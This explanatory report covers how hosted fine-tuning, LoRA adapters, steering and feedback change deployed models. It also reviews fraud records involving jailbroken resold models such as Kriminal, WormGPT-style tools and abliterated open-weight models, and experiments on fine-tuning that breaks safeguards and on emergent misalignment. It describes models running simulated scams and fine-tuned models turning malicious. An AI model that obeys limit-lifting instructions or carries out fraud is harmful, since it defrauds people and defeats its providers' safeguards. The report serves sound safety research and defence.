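# Restricting user fine-tuning of deployed AI models for harmful purposes

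## How users can change a deployed AI model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. People use these models through chat products like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Businesses build them into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider is the company that runs a model and controls access to it.

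Most providers let customers change how a deployed model behaves. Customers can train it further on their own examples, give it standing instructions, let it draw on earlier conversations and rate its answers. Most do so for ordinary reasons, such as writing support replies in a retailer's house style or sorting a law firm's contracts by type. Someone could also try to use these tools to get help with fraud or other tasks that the provider trained the model to refuse.

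### Weights, safety training and refusal

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a model's answers are largely random early in training and improve as repeated small adjustments make the weights reflect patterns in the data. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of text. Post-training then uses smaller datasets for narrower aims. One of these is safety, for which the developer trains the model to refuse requests that are likely to lead to harm. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so further training can weaken it.

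Providers also place safeguards outside the model. Microsoft, for instance, filters the prompts and answers of both original and customer fine-tuned models. A separate system monitors for repeated signs of abuse. Fine-tuning does not remove these safeguards because they are not part of the model's weights.

### Training on example answers

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer requests this training through the provider's service and does not necessarily receive the weights.

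The most common form is supervised fine-tuning. The customer uploads a file in which each line holds a conversation, including the answer the model should give. The service goes through the file, usually several times, and adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. The customer then gets a model with its own identifier and sends requests to it as they would to any other model. The sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, took about fifteen minutes.

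Fine-tuning does not require much data. OpenAI accepts a file of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets the same minimum but warns that so few examples will not noticeably influence the model's responses, and recommends hundreds or thousands. Both companies' guidance is for customers teaching the model a task. Breaking a model's safeguards can take much less data than teaching it a new skill, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported for two models of that period.

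During training, the service saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. OpenAI and Microsoft both save one after each full pass through the training file and keep the last three. Each checkpoint is a working model that the customer can deploy or train further. All three include some of the customer's training, so anyone who wants the model without it has to go back to the provider's original.

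Customers can also fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned. "The earlier version" may then refer to any of several models, some of which may already contain the change that somebody wants to remove.

### Training by score

Reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't require example answers for the model to copy. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a scoring rule that gives each answer a number. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, for each prompt in turn, the service has the model produce several answers, scores each with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

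OpenAI's worked example trains a model to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on whether the model picks the right verdict from "yes", "no" and "needs review". The other half comes from a second AI model, which compares the written explanation with the policy and a reference answer and rates it from 0 to 1. A grader can reward qualities that are hard to write down as a fixed answer, such as tone or persuasiveness.

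Reinforcement fine-tuning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, and OpenAI warns that it won't work on a task where the model's success rate is zero. In a supervised job, a checker can read the wanted behaviour in the training file. In a reinforcement job, the checker also has to examine the grader, because it defines much of that behaviour and the prompts alone may reveal little.

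A third method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model towards answers people prefer. OpenAI began closing its own self-serve fine-tuning platform in May 2026, but Microsoft lists OpenAI models for all three methods. Other companies sell hosted training for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. One such service, Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, comes with ready-made code for reinforcement learning, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*.

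### The adapter

If fine-tuning changed every weight, each customer would need a full copy of the model, which is very expensive for large models. The usual solution is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights, called the adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed the method in *LoRA* (2021), and Microsoft uses it for its hosted fine-tuning.

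Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of these W0, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W = W0 + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small, and whoever sets up the training chooses it. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same shape as W0, so the two can be added entry by entry. B starts out as all zeros, which makes BA zero as well, and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts A and B and never touches W0. (In practice a constant also scales BA, with no effect on the sizes.)

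A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. With a rank of 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries, so the adapter has 131,072 entries, or 0.78% of the original number. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, at a rank of 4. This reduced the file saved for each customer from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

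A provider can easily reverse a customer's training by subtracting the adapter's update, BA, to restore the original weights, W0. If the provider has kept the adapter in a separate file, it can just stop loading that file. Either method removes everything the adapter added, including useful skills as well as any damage to the safeguards.

An adapter's small size is a poor guide to how far it can change a model's behaviour. In experiments on open-weight models, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind only when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. In reinforcement learning, LoRA kept pace even at a rank of 1, because the score given to each answer carries very little information. One test used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which supplied about 320,000 bits if every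 score is worth one bit. Even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model in that test has about 3 million weights.

### A private copy or the shared model

Hosted fine-tuning normally changes only the customer's own copy of the model. Microsoft makes a fine-tuned model available only to the customer whose data trained it, lets that customer delete it at any time, and does not use the training file to train its general models without permission. Customers who use adapters may not each have a full copy. Thinking Machines points out that one server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them at the same time, so many customers may share one set of original weights while each gets answers shaped by its own adapter.

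Because of this separation, a fraudster who fine-tunes a model does not make it worse for the service's other customers. But those customers also never use the altered model and cannot report it, so the provider has to find the problem through its own checks or hear about it from victims outside the service.

Businesses that use OpenAI's API can make an exception to the separation by agreeing to share their fine-tuning data and feedback with the company, which may then use them to train later models.

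### Steering by instructions and memory

Steering means changing a model's behaviour through instructions, stored memory or conversation, without changing its weights. A business might begin every conversation with a hidden instruction about the role the model should play. A ChatGPT user can write custom instructions, which apply across conversations.

Memory features, which can make a model seem to learn, add text to its prompt without changing its weights. Microsoft describes its models as stateless, meaning that they keep no prompts or answers. A service that seems to remember earlier material has stored it in a separate database, and it retrieves the relevant parts and adds them to the new prompt. If that text is removed, the model answers as it would have without it.

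Steering is in principle the easiest change to undo, but in a consumer product a user may have to look for an unwanted influence in several places, without a complete list of what is there. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material that steers the model may come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The summary that users can read may leave out details, and the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

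### Feedback that reaches everyone

Some of what users type goes back into training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. By default, it does not train on data from its business products or API.

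In 2025, Anthropic similarly asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The change did not apply to commercial or API use. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that the company may still process chats that it flags for safety review or that users send in as feedback, whatever their setting.

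This training produces a new version of the model that everybody uses. An individual user has much less control over the result than a fine-tuning customer has, because the provider decides which conversations to use and what the model should learn from them. Users can't order a particular change or undo one. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, and deleting a chat with Claude only keeps it out of future training. But if many users encourage the same behavior, or if the provider gives their ratings too much weight, the change also affects people who had no part in it.

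### Who can see a change, and who can reverse it

The routes differ most in who can intervene. A person who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on their own computers without going through a provider.

| Change | What it alters | Who can inspect it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The customer's private copy | The provider, which holds the training file and the weights; the customer, who sees the file, the training metrics and the answers | The customer, by deleting the copy or returning to an earlier model; the provider, by withdrawing it |
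| Steering | Text that accompanies a request, and no weights | The user, though not always completely; the provider, within its privacy rules | The user, by editing or deleting the text; the provider, by removing it |
| Feedback used in training | The shared model | The provider | The provider |
| Fine-tuning of a downloaded open-weight model | A copy on the user's own computers | Whoever holds that copy | Whoever holds that copy |

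Customers who fine-tune a private copy of a model do not always get its weights. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download the models they fine-tune through its pay-as-you-go service for other developers' models, so they can study such a model only by prompting it. The provider can see more than the customer, but Microsoft's human reviewers may read a customer's prompts and the model's answers only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a suspicious pattern.

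### Why a training file does not settle intent

A provider that offers any of this needs to know whether it can detect a customer training or steering a model for harm. It also needs to know whether it can return a changed model to an earlier state, and what is lost if it does. Finally, it has to decide whether to limit user training at all, and for whom.

Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning done on purpose to make a model help with harm. It is harder to detect than it may seem, because it is defined by the customer's intent and the provider has only the training file. A firm that runs phishing drills for bank employees, sending them fake messages to see who clicks, might well train a model on requests paired with convincing fake emails from a bank. A gang that robs bank customers could upload an identical file. Scam text can also serve defence in other ways. For example, one of Anthropic's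 stated reasons for training on consumer chats is to get better at detecting scams and abuse.

Training data that looks harmless can also weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI described experiments in which models fine-tuned on data that was not explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, answered a broad range of harmful requests. In the same experiments, popular datasets with no harmful purpose also weakened the safeguards, though less. Because of this accidental safety loss, a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is not proof that the customer acted in bad faith.

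To judge a customer's intent, a provider therefore needs more than the training file. It can look at who the customer is, what the grader rewards, how the fine-tuned model responds to test requests, and what the customer asks the model to do once it is in service.

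## Records of fraud committed with steered or modified models

Most public knowledge of AI-assisted fraud comes from AI providers, which publish threat reports about accounts they have banned, and from security companies, which investigate the AI tools that criminals advertise to one another. In these records, fraudsters use ordinary accounts on services such as ChatGPT, buy access to commercial models from resellers, or use open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

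### Ordinary accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned earlier that year. The operators were probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds, where gangs trap workers and make them defraud people online. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

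The network ran several kinds of scam. Some operators used dating profiles to win people's trust and then offered them investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling platforms with bonuses to unlock, or as police officers collecting fines for invented crimes. The operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to generate images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. They also used it for office work, such as job advertisements and records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts, and OpenAI cautioned that people who carry out scams can be victims of exploitation themselves.

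OpenAI banned the accounts, gave identifying details to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. Based on the scammers' messages, OpenAI thought the group might have been in contact with hundreds of targets. The scammers also mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. It did not publish the number of accounts or how long they had been active, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it caught them. OpenAI does not mention fine-tuning, and everything it describes could be done by typing requests into a chat window.

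OpenAI's earlier reports describe similar behaviour. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) included a likely Cambodian "task scam" among its ten cases. *Scam operations* (October 2025) covered networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Every scam operation OpenAI had banned that year used AI mainly to do familiar work faster, and most of the requests were for simple tasks like translation.

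One of the Cambodian groups had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for fake investment experts. The operators then steered the model with prompts, pasting in messages that seemed to come from their targets and asking it to reply in character.

Another group scripted entire WhatsApp chats in which one account played an investment expert and several others played investors. A target who joined would see what looked like a lively chat among successful traders. OpenAI could see this from the victim's side because one of the group's mass text messages had reached an OpenAI investigator.

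In February 2026, OpenAI made the largest claim about victims, saying that a cluster of accounts had promoted a fake dating service to Indonesian men and likely defrauded hundreds of them a month, according to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). The scammers pressed the men to complete tasks that required large payments. Other accounts posed as law firms and impersonated real attorneys to approach fraud victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the threat report behind the story, says the dating scam found its targets through social media advertisements. An earlier group had replied to posts about golf to reach American men in their forties who worked in medicine.

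As with training files, the requests alone often do not reveal intent, and both WhatsApp's tip and the text message to the investigator came from outside ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in its October report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. The true ratio may be lower, because scammers who ask for an ordinary translation are harder to count than people who paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is genuine.

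### Resold access to commercial models

Other criminals go through a middleman such as Kriminal.ai, a website that anyone can find through Google. It sells access to an AI that supposedly refuses nothing, for $12.99 to $99 a month. The most expensive plan includes an assistant for building false identities and for "social engineering", which means manipulating people into handing over money or information. In an advertisement on a cybercrime network, the operators deny that their product is another company's model with a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

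ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that Kriminal runs on other companies' AI models. ThreatDown, Malwarebytes' business security arm, read the code that Kriminal's site sends to visitors' browsers. The code lists Kriminal's suppliers by name, next to links to the billing pages where the operators top up their credit. Grok, xAI's model, handles all chats. Some specialist tasks go to models from Mistral and Meta through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Kriminal also offers Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but the code does not show how it gets access.

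Kriminal has no model of its own. It charges customers for steering someone else's model, which it does by adding the same instructions to every request, telling the model to disregard its limits.

ThreatDown also questioned Kriminal's chatbot, which said it was Grok 4 and disclosed its instructions. The researchers treated these answers as only suggestive, because the operators could make the chatbot say anything. The code lists versions of Grok 3, so the chatbot's answer supports the code's evidence about the supplier but not about the version. ThreatDown does not link any particular fraud to the service, and the figure of more than 2,300 active users comes from Kriminal's own homepage.

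Stopping such a service is difficult because each supplier sees only part of it. The company processing the cryptocurrency payment doesn't see what the customer bought, and the hosting company doesn't see what the traffic is for. xAI does receive the requests, and its rules forbid jailbreaking Grok and reselling its answers. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on August 19 that xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind the service.

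Before Kriminal, a seller posted a similar tool on the crime forum BreachForums in February 2025, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks concluded that this tool, too, was Grok with a set of standing instructions.

Criminals can also take over an honest customer's access. Red Sky Alliance, a threat intelligence organisation, reports that the security company Trellix found a user of a Russian-speaking forum buying Claude session cookies in bulk. A session cookie is data that keeps someone logged in, so whoever holds a stolen one may be able to use the account without a password. Identity checks, which might otherwise help a provider judge intent, would then identify the honest customer instead of the criminal.

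### Modified open-weight models

The best-known early case of a model trained for crime is WormGPT, which appeared in July 2023. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, it reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned the model on malicious data, allegedly including malware and phishing templates, though this claim also served as advertising. If the claim is true, this was harmful fine-tuning done without needing a provider's service.

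Sellers later used the WormGPT name for quite different products. OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, covers tools that used mainstream models. Even sellers who use open-weight models may just write instructions for them instead of fine-tuning them. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, a criminal service that combines several legitimate models. Cato Networks found that the service had a long set of standing instructions to ignore content rules and act as an immoral hacker.

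Luciferus, a service that the security company Sophos discovered on August 24, 2026, may be closer to the original WormGPT. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports Sophos's findings. The seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion weights and no moral restrictions. Sophos could not confirm this or the seller's other claims about performance and privacy. It suspects, with low confidence, that the service uses Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the researchers asked for a program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer, the cheapest version explained how one works and supplied code, which they did not run. The test supports the claim that Luciferus answers requests for malware, but it does not show whether the seller fine-tuned the model or only gave it instructions.

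The forum advertisement lists subscriptions from $35 to $75 a month and a custom plan in which the seller trains a private model on the buyer's data. This would be hosted fine-tuning from a provider that welcomes harmful uses. The custom plan does not appear on the Luciferus website, which also gives different prices, and Sophos did not report that anyone had bought the plan.

Most criminals seem to have little interest in building their own models. ReliaQuest, another security company, reviewed discussions on criminal forums and found that members mostly tried to manipulate commercial models or switched to open-weight models with fewer safeguards, because both options were cheaper and more reliable than building a new model.

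### Counting models without safeguards

Many of these open-weight models are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. ThreatDown counted 6,644 that month. SiliconANGLE reported that users had downloaded those models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

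Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. It builds on a 2024 discovery by the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration does not require training on examples, so the number of models tagged as abliterated does not measure harmful fine-tuning.

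A tag also does not prove that a model's safeguards are gone. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and some tagged models still refuse some requests. One uploader reports a refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests, based on their own tests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face, tested only a selection of the modified models, so its results do not show how many of the rest work as their labels suggest.

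Tags are also a poor guide to a model's purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Transformer that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A novelist who wants a convincing villain and a fraudster could both download the same model. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but they do not automatically prohibit models without safeguards. In early October, the site removed one model whose uploader had advertised it for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, and the company did not answer Transformer's questions about the difference.

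The total may also be too high, because several entries can be versions of one original model and the same person can download a model many times. Or it may be too low, because a search by tag misses every modified model that has no tag. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for more of these models by mapping how models and training datasets are related, starting from a small set of known examples. It found over 11,000 uncensored models, well above the July 2026 count, even though it came out a year earlier.

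*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also provides better evidence of misuse than the tags do. It documents uncensored models in hundreds of malicious applications, some of which offered to generate malicious code or sexual images of children.

### Simulated scams

Incident records rarely show how much of a scam the model could have carried out alone, so researchers have tried to find out with simulations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with police and policy experts on tests involving romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It compared the models' help with what a person could find through a web search. The standard models added little, but open-weight models that had lost their safeguards through fine-tuning gave substantially more help.

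That comparison is the most direct evidence here that modifying a model matters for fraud. But AISI measured advice to a human criminal, and models have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own.

In *Cheap Date?* (2026), Francis, Bright and Gallacher tested whether AI agents could run a romance scam on their own. They simulated a dating site, a social network and email, and gave 19 models ten attempts each. An attempt succeeded if the agent sent an email asking for a bank transfer, with payment details included. Human reviewers checked the automatic scoring.

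According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), only 21 of the 190 attempts (11%) reached the stage of requesting a bank transfer, all of them by open-weight models. Each model had ten attempts, so at least three models must have succeeded. The closed models generally stopped earlier, which the researchers credit to their safeguards, while some of the smaller open-weight models were not capable enough to finish. The researchers did not try to jailbreak any model or adapt the prompts to it.

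The successful attempts cost about $0.20 each in model use, which is only part of the cost of running a scam. Francis and colleagues estimate that using capable open-weight models could make scams more than 90% cheaper than using human labour. The simulated targets were programmed to cooperate, whereas real people hesitate, ask for video calls or stop replying, and real dating sites ban accounts. The experiment shows that some models can carry out all the steps, but it did not measure how many people would pay.

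Another simulation suggests that closed models do not reliably refuse to run scams. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), who works at the security company F-Secure, asked ten hosted models to play someone who is giving away garden furniture and wants the delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. Each model had 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, from trusting to wary. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations.

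| Model | Conversations in which the buyer paid (of 120) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 104 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (closed) | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (closed) | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (closed) | 0 |

The results probably differ because the requests were different. Honest sellers also charge for delivery, and Squire's instructions never used the word "scam", so a model could conclude that it was helping a real seller, and some reasoned along those lines. But in 133 conversations, the model identified a possible scam and the buyer still paid. The wary buyer, who wanted evidence of the seller's identity, never paid the OpenAI or Anthropic models, which usually agreed to take payment on delivery instead.

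In Squire's test, the same model played both seller and buyer, and the buyer was instructed to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. The 61% payment rate is therefore little evidence of how human buyers would respond. The test does show that several closed models will take part in a fraud that resembles ordinary business. This is consistent with the translations and sales messages in OpenAI's threat reports.

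Grok refused all 120 times in Squire's test, yet it is the main model behind Kriminal. These findings are consistent because Squire used a newer version with plain instructions, while Kriminal's code lists older versions and its prompt targets their safeguards.

### No documented case of hosted fine-tuning

None of these threat reports and investigations documents a fraud in which someone used a model they had fine-tuned through a legitimate provider's service. WormGPT's creator reportedly started from a model that anyone could download, and the custom plan for Luciferus is an unverified offer from a criminal seller.

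One possible reason is that fraudsters do not need hosted fine-tuning. The people in Poipet got translations, false identities and forged documents from ordinary accounts, and anyone who wants a model with fewer safeguards can download one for free. A fine-tuning job would cost money and give the provider a copy of the training file.

Such fraud may also have happened without becoming public. A case enters the public record only if somebody notices the fraud, connects it to a particular AI system and decides to publish. OpenAI can search the conversations of a suspicious ChatGPT account. If a gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, investigators may have only the messages that victims received, which usually do not show which model wrote them. The large number of cases involving ChatGPT is therefore partly a result of OpenAI's ability to search its users' conversations, and does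 not mean that most AI-assisted fraud is committed with ChatGPT.

Skilled criminals are probably underrepresented too. OpenAI found that some scammers tried to disguise their use of AI, and those who succeed are less likely to appear in a report.

Publication adds another bias because providers choose which cases to describe, and reporting a network they have already banned makes them look vigilant. Security companies sell protection against the threats they write about. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal, for example, ends with an advertisement for a longer report and a warning that readers have six months to prepare. Criminal sellers exaggerate as well. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) notes that Trellix could not independently verify everything about MessiahGPT. Sophos likewise could not verify the claims about Luciferus.

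Incident databases that draw on the same publications do not correct for any of this. The OECD's entry on WormGPT variants, for example, relies on published articles, including a security company's blog post. Such databases make tools that attract press coverage easy to find but omit frauds that nobody wrote about.

These records can show that a type of fraud exists, but not how common it is. The lack of a case involving hosted fine-tuning is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Providers are best placed to find out, especially if they can compare training files with records of how customers used the resulting models.

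## Experiments on how fine-tuning weakens safeguards and how training can be constrained

Researchers have shown repeatedly that hosted fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. They have also tested ways for a provider to constrain the training so that the model learns the customer's task but still refuses harmful requests.

### Ten examples for under $0.20

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's hosted service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now obsolete, on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 requests for things that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5.

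The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm rating, and found that the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. In Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, fine-tuning on ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%, and fine-tuning on fifty raised it to about 80%.

OpenAI's checks did not stop these fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing toxic for a moderation tool to flag, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

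Fine-tuning on harmless data caused a smaller, accidental loss of safety. After training on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A similar collection called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The loss was consistently worse for requests involving fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds of request.

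### Later measurements

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how reliably the effect of fine-tuning on safety can be measured. They produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open-weight models and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Training on the Alpaca or Dolly datasets always made the models less safe, but how much less depended partly on chance.

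Every training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five seeds, changing nothing else. In the most extreme case, the harmful-response rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Even a single finished model scored differently from one test to the next, because text generation is partly random. A study that trains each model once therefore can't show that one defence is better than another by a few percentage points.

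Fraser and colleagues got a different result from OpenAI's hosted service. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after training on the same harmless data. It refused more often, but some of the answers it did give were more offensive than anything the original model had written. The job's log showed that OpenAI had tested the finished model against its usage policies before letting the customer use it. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had added safeguards since 2023, but they couldn't tell whether these acted during training or afterwards.

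Open-weight models do not come with such a service. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that included new experiments, found that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can weaken the safeguards of models trained to follow instructions. How well an attack worked depended heavily on the model, and larger models were not consistently safer or more vulnerable.

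### Why so little training is enough

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a language model's answer. The chat version of Llama 2, for example, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

A refusal is the natural way to continue an answer that begins with an apology, even for a model without safety training. The version of Llama 2 that Meta had not yet trained for safety had a harmful-response rate of 68.6%, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

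They also compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training had taught the model not to start a harmful answer, but had done little to stop it from continuing one.

Safeguards disappear quickly partly because training on harmful examples most changes the probabilities of a harmful answer's opening tokens, the ones to which a safety-trained model assigns the lowest probability. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

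One remedy is to extend safety training beyond the first few tokens of a response before customers fine-tune the model. Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after a response had begun harmfully. The model lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but harmful fine-tuning could still break its safeguards. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as concentrated in the first few tokens, though it relies on the 2024 study for this.

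Training on new material also seems to weaken a model's safeguards more than training on familiar material. Fraser and colleagues had a Llama model answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The model lost far less safety than it did when trained on the datasets' original answers, so the fine-tuning process itself can't account for most of the loss. This is a problem because customers fine-tune models to teach them something new.

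### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that a test of refusals would miss. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

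The fine-tuned GPT-4o also produced harmful answers in conversations unrelated to code. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice in response to ordinary questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they were malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

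Results on the eight questions overstate how often misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose those questions because they brought out interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same flawed code did not have it either when the user had asked for flawed code, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code. An assistant that hands over flawed code without disclosing the flaws is deceiving its user, and the model may learn to act like that kind of assistant in general.

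Models with emergent misalignment mostly still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing helped with harmful requests but did not turn malicious in ordinary conversation. A fraudster would probably prefer the second kind. Emergent misalignment is more of a danger to honest customers whose training data contains bad advice or faulty work, and to the people who use their models.

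Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found it in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once.

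Model size is only part of the explanation, because all 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein trained them on reckless medical advice. That test was easier to fail because many of its questions concerned safety and harm, which the medical data addressed directly. But in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between datasets in a model with only 7 billion weights. After training on insecure code, 4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 20% to 26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

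Nobody has fully explained why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that making a model generally misaligned takes a smaller change to its weights than making it misaligned in only one field. Betley and colleagues cite work showing that training GPT-4o on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature inside the model, which then becomes active in unrelated conversations.

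### Stopping early

A provider can constrain a hosted job in ways that the customer cannot remove. The simplest is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training on insecure code and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint, and 75% in the worst case.

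The learning rate controls how far each training update moves a model's weights. Lowering it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Neither this nor choosing an earlier checkpoint is certain to work with other data. None of the models trained on medical advice had a safe checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the task performance.

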